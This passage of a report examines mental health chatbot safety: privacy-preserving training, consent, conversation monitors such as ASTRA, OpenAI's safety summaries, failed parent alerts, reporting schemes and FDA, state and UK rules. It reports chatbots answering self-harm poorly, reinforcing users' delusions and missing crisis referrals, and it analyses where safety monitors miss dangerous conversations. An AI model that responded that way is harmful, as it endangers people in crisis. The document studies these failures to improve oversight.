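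Outsiders can't check the labels against the original conversations, because the charity's data can't be published. The study also has no information about how the texters were doing later. The conversations, from 2016 to 2023, were with human volunteers, so they show how people seek help from a person, which may differ from how they talk to a chatbot.

### Training without pooling the conversations

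*EMPATH* used data from one organisation. If several clinics wanted to train a chatbot together, they could use federated learning, in which a model learns from each clinic's conversations without the clinics sharing them. Xue and colleagues combined it with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one participant. Their system works in repeated rounds:

1. A central server sends every site the current model.
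2. Each site trains a small add-on to the model with its own conversations. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, for example, the add-on could consist of two thin grids with 65,536 numbers altogether, instead of about 16.8 million.
3. Each site calculates the change Δ that its training made to the add-on.
4. If the change is too large, the site shrinks it to a maximum size C, by multiplying Δ by min(1, C/‖Δ‖), where ‖Δ‖ is its size. This is called clipping.
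5. The site adds random noise and sends the result to the server.
6. The server averages the results, giving more weight to sites with more conversations, and starts the next round.

Without the noise, someone who saw a site's changes might still be able to work out something about its conversations. Differential privacy limits this risk. Let D and D′ be two collections of data that are the same except that one participant is missing from D′. A training method M satisfies the limit if, for every set of possible results O,

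P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

A small ε means strong protection, and δ allows for a small chance that the limit set by ε fails. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, the participant's involvement can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

The standard deviation of the noise is

σ = S√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where S is the most that one participant can change the result. With δ at one in 100,000 and ε at 1, σ is about 4.8 times S. Halving ε doubles the noise. Averaging over many sites reduces it again, by the square root of their number if they are the same size. With 100 sites it falls to a tenth, but with four it falls only to a half.

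Adding noise to protect privacy mainly obscures rare cases. Suppose a helpline publishes how many conversations mention each problem, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count. A problem that came up 2,000 times would still be reported to within about 1% most of the time. A problem that came up three times might appear as 14 or as nothing, so nobody could tell from the published count whether it had come up at all.

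Training has the same difficulty. In the system by Xue and colleagues, the limit protects each site as a whole, so the finished model must be nearly the same whether or not any one clinic takes part. If only one clinic treats Cambodian patients who describe anxiety as tightness in their arms and legs, the model can learn very little about this pattern from that clinic's data. Protecting each patient instead could let the model learn what 50 of the clinic's patients have in common, but it would still learn little from a case that occurred once.

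With federated learning, developers also can't read the conversations. This means they can't look for situations they hadn't imagined, notice that a clinic's counsellors gave poor advice or use the conversations to write new tests. Federated learning may improve a chatbot's ordinary replies but do little to reveal edge cases.

Nobody has shown that federated learning works for training mental health chatbots on real counselling records. Xue and colleagues trained their chatbot on AI-written dialogues. In *Enhancing Mental Health Support through Human-AI Collaboration*, AlMakinah, Norcini-Pala and colleagues (2025) propose a federated chatbot whose replies clinicians would continually check, but they present a design rather than a trial. In a real project, each clinic would also need a legal basis for using its patients' conversations, even if they never left the clinic.

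### Paying people to write

Clinicians can invent conversations, so no client has to reveal anything. *KokoroChat* (2025), the collection of role-played Japanese sessions, includes feedback on each session from the counsellor who played the client. Open models fine-tuned on the sessions gave better counselling replies. The feedback supplies some of the expert judgement that chat logs lack, though it comes from someone who was pretending to be distressed.

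The main weakness of invented messages is that writers include what they expect users to say. People who have been suicidal or manic, or have had an eating disorder, could add what they typed at the time, or what they wanted to type and didn't, and change the facts that would identify them. They might produce better ambiguous messages than a clinician or a language model would. But people remember a crisis imperfectly, and revisiting it can be painful, so a project should pay them properly, have a clinician available and let them stop without losing their pay.

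Paying people to write example conversations would work especially well alongside summaries of real use. If a summary showed that some users ask for farewell letters disguised as fiction, a developer could hire clinicians and people with lived experience to write 50 such conversations. These test cases would reflect what real users do without using any user's words.

### Is collecting the data itself a harm?

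Most of these routes use data from people in distress, who may gain nothing from taking part. If the data leaks, they could lose a job or a relationship. People may also say less, or not seek help at all, if they think researchers will read their messages. If a helpline asked for permission to collect data at the start of every conversation, and one person in 500 left as a result, 200 out of every 100,000 people would go without its help.

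The main reply is that chatbots already talk to people in crisis on an enormous scale, and too little is known about the results. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* attributes this partly to deliberate secrecy by the companies. The Center for Humane Technology, a US advocacy group, points out that the public knows how ChatGPT talked to Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, only because his family searched for the conversations. It argues that society shouldn't have to depend on lawsuits for this evidence.

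This reply is convincing for conversations that companies already store. A breach could expose these users whether or not anyone studies their chats, and a careful summary adds little risk. The reply is a much weaker reason for a clinic to start recording sessions, because that creates a sensitive record where none existed. Role-play or a small group of volunteers can meet much of the need there. The reply also justifies only research that makes chatbots safer, not a company's use of such conversations to make a companion app more engaging.

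### Consent, withdrawal and control

A service could ask for research consent a few days after a crisis instead of in the middle of it, explain in a few sentences who would read the conversation and why, and treat silence as a refusal. This would still miss many people who got worse or never wanted contact again. The service should report how many people it asked and how many agreed, so that researchers know how many people the data leaves out.

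Users write about partners, parents and colleagues who never consented to take part, so removing only the user's details from a log isn't enough. Relatives supplied some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, and one participant had died by suicide. A family may have good reasons to share such a log, but researchers can't ask the person who wrote it for consent.

Donors can withdraw a conversation most easily while it sits in one controlled archive, which can delete it and tell approved researchers to do the same. After a dataset is published, other people may have copied it. Once a developer has trained a model on the conversation, deleting it doesn't remove what the model learned, and retraining without it may be expensive. Services should therefore tell donors when their conversation will enter a training set and that they can't fully withdraw it after that date.

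Whoever controls access also decides which questions researchers can ask. In its pilot, Anthropic chose groups it already knew, and its staff made the final decision on what to share. But it let the researchers choose their questions and publish unflattering findings, and it published the summaries they received. Transluce published a template of its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These steps make it easier to see how much freedom the researchers had, but a company can still turn down a study or end the arrangement.

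Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure archives. An independent committee that includes clinicians, privacy specialists and people who have used crisis services could run such an archive. The committee would need the power to approve studies that might embarrass the company and to refuse uses such as advertising.

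## What oversight is needed after a chatbot is released?

Even with better data and harder tests, a developer can release a chatbot that fails in ways nobody foresaw. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains why testing can't rule this out. People can type an almost endless variety of messages, a language model can answer the same message differently each time, and researchers still understand little of what a model has learned. People with psychosis or mania may also write in unusual ways that few training examples or tests cover.

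Oversight after release has to catch such failures and bring them to someone who can act. Suppose a woman tells a therapy chatbot that she no longer sees the point of anything. Software can flag her message, and a record of earlier conversations can show that she wrote something similar last week. A trained person can read the exchange and help her reach a crisis service. If the chatbot answers badly, she or her therapist can report it, outside auditors can test whether it answers other users the same way, and a regulator can require the developer to fix it.

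Few services have all these layers. The developers of the 21 therapy chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed put most of their effort into the model and much less into what happens after release.

### Software that watches the conversation

A chatbot's safety training can fail when a user keeps pushing, and a strict filter can cut off a helpful conversation. One solution is to have a separate program monitor the conversation for danger, so that the chatbot can still discuss painful subjects.

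*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of ASTRA, a safety monitor for chatbot conversations. ASTRA gives a language model, GPT-5-Chat, a whole conversation and instructions written by three clinicians. The model then answers yes or no to whether each of eight kinds of risk is present, four in the user's messages and four in the chatbot's. The researchers had to replace the hosting service's standard content filter so that the model could process text about suicide and violence.

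Licensed clinicians wrote 100 test conversations between users and an AI therapist, most of them 15 to 60 turns long. About half the risks were overt and the rest were subtle, such as a remark that life was pointless. Two people rated every conversation using the same instructions as ASTRA, and a third settled their disagreements. The table compares ASTRA's answers with these ratings.

| What ASTRA looked for | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
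|---|---|---|---|
| User: thoughts of self-harm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| User: thoughts of harming others | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| User: flirting | 98% | 100% | 89% |
| User: using the chatbot for something else | 96% | 85% | 85% |
| Chatbot: poor response to self-harm | 94% | 74% | 100% |
| Chatbot: poor response to thoughts of harming others | 98% | 93% | 93% |
| Chatbot: flirting | 99% | 94% | 100% |
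| Chatbot: rude, repetitive or inappropriate remarks | 91% | 68% | 94% |

The accuracy figures make ASTRA look better than it was. The published figures imply that the chatbot responded poorly to self-harm in 23 of the 100 conversations, so a program that never flagged a poor response would have been 77% accurate. ASTRA was 94% accurate but still missed six of the 23. It was better at detecting that a user was in danger than at detecting that the chatbot had responded poorly, which is what a developer most needs to know.

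Even the perfect result for detecting users' thoughts of self-harm is based on only about 21 conversations. The 95% confidence interval for recall goes down to 84%, and the data are also consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 5%. Such conversations are far rarer in ordinary traffic, so even with a much lower rate, false alarms would far outnumber real cases.

For self-harm and harm to others alone, ASTRA made a mistake in nine of the 100 conversations, missing a risk in seven and raising a false alarm in two. It also assessed each conversation as a whole, while a live monitor would have to assess the risk after every message, including before the danger is clear.

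Szoke and colleagues write that their study doesn't show ASTRA is ready for real use. They suggest running a monitor like ASTRA several times and taking the majority verdict, because the same model can give different answers to the same text. They also ask whether a monitor should lean towards false alarms, as a smoke detector does. The makers of Clare R, one of the chatbots in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, deliberately chose to accept more false alarms and had people check what the software flagged. This only works if enough people are available to check.

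### Remembering earlier danger

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can miss a danger that spans several. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that he doesn't expect to see the summer, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask for care instructions for his dog. Thursday's request looks ordinary without Monday's chat.

OpenAI tried to close this gap with "safety summaries", described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). A model trained for the task writes a short, factual note when a conversation contains signs of serious risk. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, the note can inform how carefully ChatGPT responds. For example, ChatGPT might decline to give certain details or try to calm the situation. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it does not use them to personalise ordinary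 chats.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to be difficult. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. Within long single conversations, it improved by 50% and 16% respectively. The single-conversation gains presumably came from new training rather than the summaries, since there was no earlier conversation to summarise.

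As with its October 2025 figures, the company did not publish the rates behind these percentages. But if the 50% gain was relative, the starting rate was at most two-thirds, because anything higher would have risen past 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the starting rate was at most 50%. Either way, before the update ChatGPT gave the intended response in at most two-thirds of these hard tests on suicide and self-harm.

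The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect later conversations. For example, if the model writes that a user has planned suicide when only a character in the user's novel has, ChatGPT may treat harmless questions as dangerous until the summary expires.

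The summaries pose a privacy problem because they keep a record of someone's worst moments after the conversation ends. A person who opens a new chat may well believe they are starting afresh. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries only "for a limited time", but its announcement doesn't give a number of days or describe any way for users to read or correct them. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries do little harm to everyday chats, but it doesn't show whether users who knew about them would accept them.

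A fixed expiry date for the notes and a plain explanation would reduce this drawback, but a short period would also reduce the benefit. If a note expires after a week, the chatbot can't use it to connect two conversations a month apart. OpenAI worked with mental health experts on how long ChatGPT should take earlier danger into account, and it could publish the period they chose and their reasons.

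### People who check what the software finds

Someone has to decide what to do about an alarm. Therabot's researchers read every message during their trial, but Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that a widely used service could do this. They suggest that software sort conversations by risk and send the most worrying ones to trained staff. Clinicians already supervise Limbic Care, a chatbot used alongside group therapy in Britain's National Health Service, and moderators review flagged conversations on Clare and Emohaa. Most of the reviewed studies reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot.

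A company can also promise human review and hire too few people to do it. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about therapy chatbots. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a question about how to stop companies from meeting a human-review requirement with inadequate staffing. Chase Chick, whose company runs an app in which licensed counsellors step in when there are signs of danger, answered that the rules should require enough licensed staff for the number of users. He also wanted licence holders to be accountable if they can't keep up.

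"Enough" has to mean more than enough on average. Suppose one reviewer takes 10 minutes per case and can therefore handle six an hour. If alarms arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the reviewer can handle μ an hour, the average wait in a standard model of a queue is

λ / (μ(μ − λ)).

If one reviewer can handle six alarms an hour and three arrive, the average wait is 3 / (6 × 3) hours, or 10 minutes. If five arrive, it is 5 / (6 × 1) hours, or 50 minutes, even though the reviewer is still free for one minute in six. A service that staffs for its average load will therefore keep people waiting when alarms bunch together, perhaps at night. A regulator could require companies to publish how long the slowest 5% of cases wait, since staff counts don't show this.

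False alarms lengthen the queue, and clinicians who see many of them are likely to read later alerts less carefully. Another speaker at the meeting, Brooke Trainum, pointed out that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts. Human review also means that a stranger may read what someone believed they were telling only a machine, so a service should tell users when this can happen.

### Handing someone over to human help

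Most of the crisis procedures that Olisaeloka and colleagues found sent people to a helpline or emergency service. Three studies described only general advice to seek help in an emergency. Clare R also blocked further use of the app when it detected a safety concern. This prevents another bad reply, but leaves someone who won't call a stranger with nobody to talk to.

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee discussed making the hand-off easier with a button that would connect a user with more support, including emergency services where appropriate, in a single tap. Members also wanted patients to agree with their clinician beforehand on what to do if their symptoms got worse. With such a plan, patients don't have to decide whom to call during a crisis, but many people who use general-purpose chatbots for support have no clinician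 to make one with.

A company can count how often its chatbot displays a helpline number, but this doesn't show whether anyone called or got an answer. A better measure would track each step from the offer of help to the user speaking to someone. The chatbot could ask a few minutes later whether the user got through, and suggest another route if not. Users' replies would also reveal failures that a test of the chatbot's wording can't detect, such as a disconnected number or an hour's wait.

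### When ChatGPT's alerts to parents failed

Some services try to bring in another person without waiting for the user to act. Since September 2025, a parent who links their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account has been able to receive alerts in certain high-risk situations. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders on 18 August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17.

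In October, Common Sense Media's research arm published its test results in Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that none of these accounts triggered an alert, although some conversations lasted up to an hour. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. Overall, the tests triggered two parent alerts across 450 prompts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). This count is not a failure rate, since several prompts can belong to one conversation and a single alert could cover them all.

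The institute concluded that the alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, the system would miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time. OpenAI told Fried that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.

Either explanation would account for alerts on old accounts but not on new ones, because the old accounts had both a longer history and more time to link. Someone could settle the question by linking new accounts, waiting two days and repeating the conversations. If no alerts came, the linking delay would not be the problem. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, some risk remains, because a parent who sets up alerts after a frightening evening may assume they work at once.

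The two sides also disagree about referrals to crisis services. The institute's testers found that after the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals they considered warranted, though it generally refused to give instructions for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI replied that, in its larger dataset, ChatGPT displayed more helplines to under-18s during the period. Both statements can be true. If 1,000 teenagers needed a referral in July and 2,000 in September, and ChatGPT gave one to 73% of them each month, the number of helplines displayed would double while the share of missed referrals stayed at 27%.

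OpenAI does not believe the tests reflect how its safeguards work in practice. The institute receives philanthropic and industry funding, including from makers of some products it evaluates, and says it has complete editorial independence. OpenAI could answer the main criticism by publishing how many conversations met its own standard for an alert, how many alerts it sent and how long they took to arrive.

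Alerts also reach parents only if OpenAI identifies the user as a teenager and the accounts are linked. Testers registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13. The accounts never switched to the teenage version, even after many days. OpenAI says it deliberately uses several signals to estimate age, that this can take up to two weeks, and that it applies some extra protections in the meantime.

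### Would people stop confiding?

An alert that works perfectly could still do harm if it makes people hide their thoughts. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, most of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Some of them probably chose a chatbot because they expected the conversation to stay private.

Suppose 1,000 teenagers would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and the system alerts a parent in half of the cases. If nobody changes their behaviour, 500 parents find out. But if 200 of the teenagers stay silent because they know about the alerts, only 400 parents find out. The 200 get no supportive reply, and their parents get no alert. Whether this is better than no alerts depends on what the 400 parents do. Some will sit down with their child and call a doctor, while others will take the phone away. A few may be the cause of the child's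 distress, like the abusive aunt whom one simulated teenager described in SAFE-Teen.

The size of this effect is uncertain, and a company can't measure it just by counting disclosures, because a drop after alerts begin could mean that fewer teenagers are in danger or that more are keeping quiet. Researchers could introduce alerts for some families a few months before others and compare how the teenagers are doing, using a confidential survey that doesn't go through the chatbot.

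In the meantime, services can reduce the risk that teenagers stay silent by explaining, before any crisis, what triggers an alert. They can reserve alerts for serious and immediate danger, tell the teenager before sending one, and let families name another trusted adult in advance. Adult users should have at least as much control as teenagers over whether a service contacts anyone.

### How reports could reveal what nobody foresaw

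A monitor such as ASTRA looks for the risks on its list, but people can report harm in their own words, whether or not it is listed. Dohnány and colleagues therefore propose a central platform where users, and professionals such as teachers and therapists, could report new problems with chatbots. Their model is the Yellow Card scheme of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), through which patients and health workers in Britain report suspected side effects of medicines. They don't have to prove that the medicine was to blame.

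Such a platform could reveal problems too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and a particular failure harms one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people. If one in 20 of those people reports it, the platform would receive about five reports. A therapist who saw only one of these cases might think it was a fluke, but someone who reads all five reports can see a pattern.

Regulators of medicines also look for problems that come up unusually often with one product. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio,

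PRR = (a / n) / (b / m),

where a of the n reports about one product mention the problem, and b of the m reports about all the others do. Suppose 20 of 400 reports about one chatbot say that a user stopped taking their medication, compared with 40 of 4,000 reports about other chatbots. The ratio is 5% divided by 1%, or 5. This doesn't prove that the chatbot is at fault, since a news story may have prompted people to report that problem, but it gives investigators a reason to read the conversations and run a test.

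A central record might have helped with Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, because the organisations involved seem to have dealt with each early complaint separately. Anyone who had seen the reports together might have asked whether the chatbot had changed.

Reports can't show how common a harm is, because most people never report and nobody knows how many don't. People whose delusions a chatbot has reinforced may be delighted with it, so relatives and clinicians need to be able to report on their behalf. A useful report would give the date, the product and version if known, what the chatbot wrote and what happened afterwards. People should not have to submit the whole conversation, because many would rather not report than share it.

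Companies and regulators would also have to agree on what counts as harm. None of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed defined an adverse event for a generative chatbot, and only two, the trials of Therabot and of Woebot's generative version, formally monitored such events. The Woebot trial recorded four undesired replies, including one that endorsed being hungover after drinking. If one company counts every odd reply and another counts only hospital admissions, the first will look more dangerous because it monitors more carefully.

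### Letting outsiders check

Reports show that something has gone wrong, and independent tests can show when and how often it happens. Transluce's evaluation of how chatbots respond to people in crisis is a useful model because of the terms on which it took place.

Transluce had special access to the consumer apps of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it published a template of the agreements so outsiders can see what kind of terms applied. It also publicly disclosed the conditions that might have affected its independence, access or openness, following the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard.

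Transluce also released its evidence as a dataset, *SimMH-Chat*, which contains the simulated conversations, over a million verdicts from the automated judges, the descriptions of the simulated users and the rubrics. A psychiatrist who thinks a rubric is too lenient can read the conversations and regrade them. Nobody outside OpenAI can recheck its results for safety summaries this way.

The arrangement still depended on the companies' consent. A company that expects bad results can refuse access, and an evaluation of models released up to July 2026 can't cover later updates. At the FDA committee's meeting, two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed requiring makers of mental health chatbots to provide a connection that lets researchers, clinicians and patients test the chatbots at any time. The testers would use simulated people in crisis, so the tests wouldn't expose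 anyone's conversations.

Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, told the same meeting that developers should test their chatbots continually and that the FDA should audit how they test. This is more practical than having a regulator retest every update, but it relies on developers to look for the right problems. Surprise tests by outsiders could show whether a company's own testing misses anything important.

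### What the FDA has and hasn't done

The committee's meeting on 6 November 2025 covered products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness, not general-purpose chatbots. By then, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members thought it could widen access to treatment, but they wanted better evidence than a comparison with a waiting list. Trials should include people like those who would use the chatbot, measure both symptoms and how well patients function, and count how often the chatbot misses a danger. After release, the maker should watch for changes in the chatbot's behaviour, signs of overuse and use for purposes it wasn't designed for. Patients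 and clinicians should have a clear way to report harm.

Members saw much more risk in selling such a chatbot without a prescription, and more still in letting it diagnose people by itself. For anyone aged 21 or under, they wanted large trials that involved specialists in child mental health. This advice doesn't bind the FDA or any company.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA announced a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency explains in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026) that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't change FDA policy. The public had until 19 October to comment. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that hundreds of comments had come in. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA plans to use the feedback for future guidance.

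The law firm Covington analysed the FDA's discussion paper in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA proposes to judge risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by what could happen if someone relies on a wrong answer. A chatbot that explains what a panic attack is would rank low, and one that decides by itself whether a suicidal patient needs urgent care would rank very high. But the FDA's paper doesn't settle which products count as medical devices, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

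Companies can present similar chatbots as either treatment or "wellness" products. At the committee's meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the support app Ash, argued that well-designed wellness chatbots carry little risk and that existing rules are enough. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, replied in effect that the categories overlap, since a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her argument is stronger on safety, because users may tell a chatbot that they want to die even if its label limits what the company can promise.

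The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if a company monitored its product closely afterwards. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable because rare harms often appear only in wide use. But Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen warned the committee that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later, and that companies may cite its approval in their defense when someone is harmed. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with products that constantly change. Accepting more uncertainty would therefore be reasonable only if the FDA required prompt reports of harm, had the staff to read them, and had the power to suspend a product.

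The paper also addresses the problem that Tessa's owners did not foresee. The FDA would hold the maker of a finished device responsible for evaluating it, even if another company supplied the language model. The agency asked how makers could detect and respond to changes in that model, for example through contracts or technical controls.

### What state and British rules require

Some state laws cover products that the FDA has not regulated. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many of these referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue.

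New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also remind users at regular intervals that they are not talking to a person.

In August 2025, Illinois instead restricted the use of AI in therapy. The law bars anyone from offering or advertising AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions by itself, but they may use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. The law prevents some misleading claims, but it does little to protect people who confide in a chatbot that isn't presented as a therapist.

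Under the MHRA's guidance in Britain, mental health software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose and it does more than simple tasks such as displaying fixed information. The maker must then have evidence that the software is safe and works as intended, and must report serious incidents. Olisaeloka and colleagues think these standards need adapting for chatbots that converse without a clinician.

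The table shows how the rules differ, with the state laws as their legislatures passed them in 2025.

| Rule | Evidence of safety or benefit | Reporting | Crisis protocol | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committee's advice (not binding) | Yes, including controlled trials | Yes, of harm | Yes | No |
| FDA discussion paper (not binding) | Asks what to require | Asks what to require | No specific rule | Leaves the boundary open |
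| California, SB 243 | No | Yearly count of crisis referrals from July 2027 | Yes | Possibly, if they can act as companions |
| New York | No | No | Yes | Possibly, if designed to simulate a relationship |
| Illinois | No | No | No | Only if someone offers them as therapy |
| UK device rules | Yes | Yes, of serious incidents | Only as part of managing a device's risks | Only if the maker intends a medical purpose |

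The rules that demand the most evidence therefore apply to products intended as treatment, but many people talk about their troubles with chatbots those rules don't cover. The European Union's AI Act does cover general-purpose AI systems. Dohnány and colleagues note that it requires these systems to undergo evaluation and adversarial testing, and their makers to track serious incidents. Whether this reveals psychological harm will depend on whether companies hear about it and count it as serious.

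California's yearly reports will give the public a count of referrals, but that count includes only people whose danger the software detected. An operator whose detector misses half of its users in crisis could report fewer referrals than an operator with a better detector, and so appear to have safer users. Requiring each operator to have independent clinicians check a random sample of unflagged conversations, under strict privacy rules, would begin to show how many people the software misses, though the sample would have to be very large.
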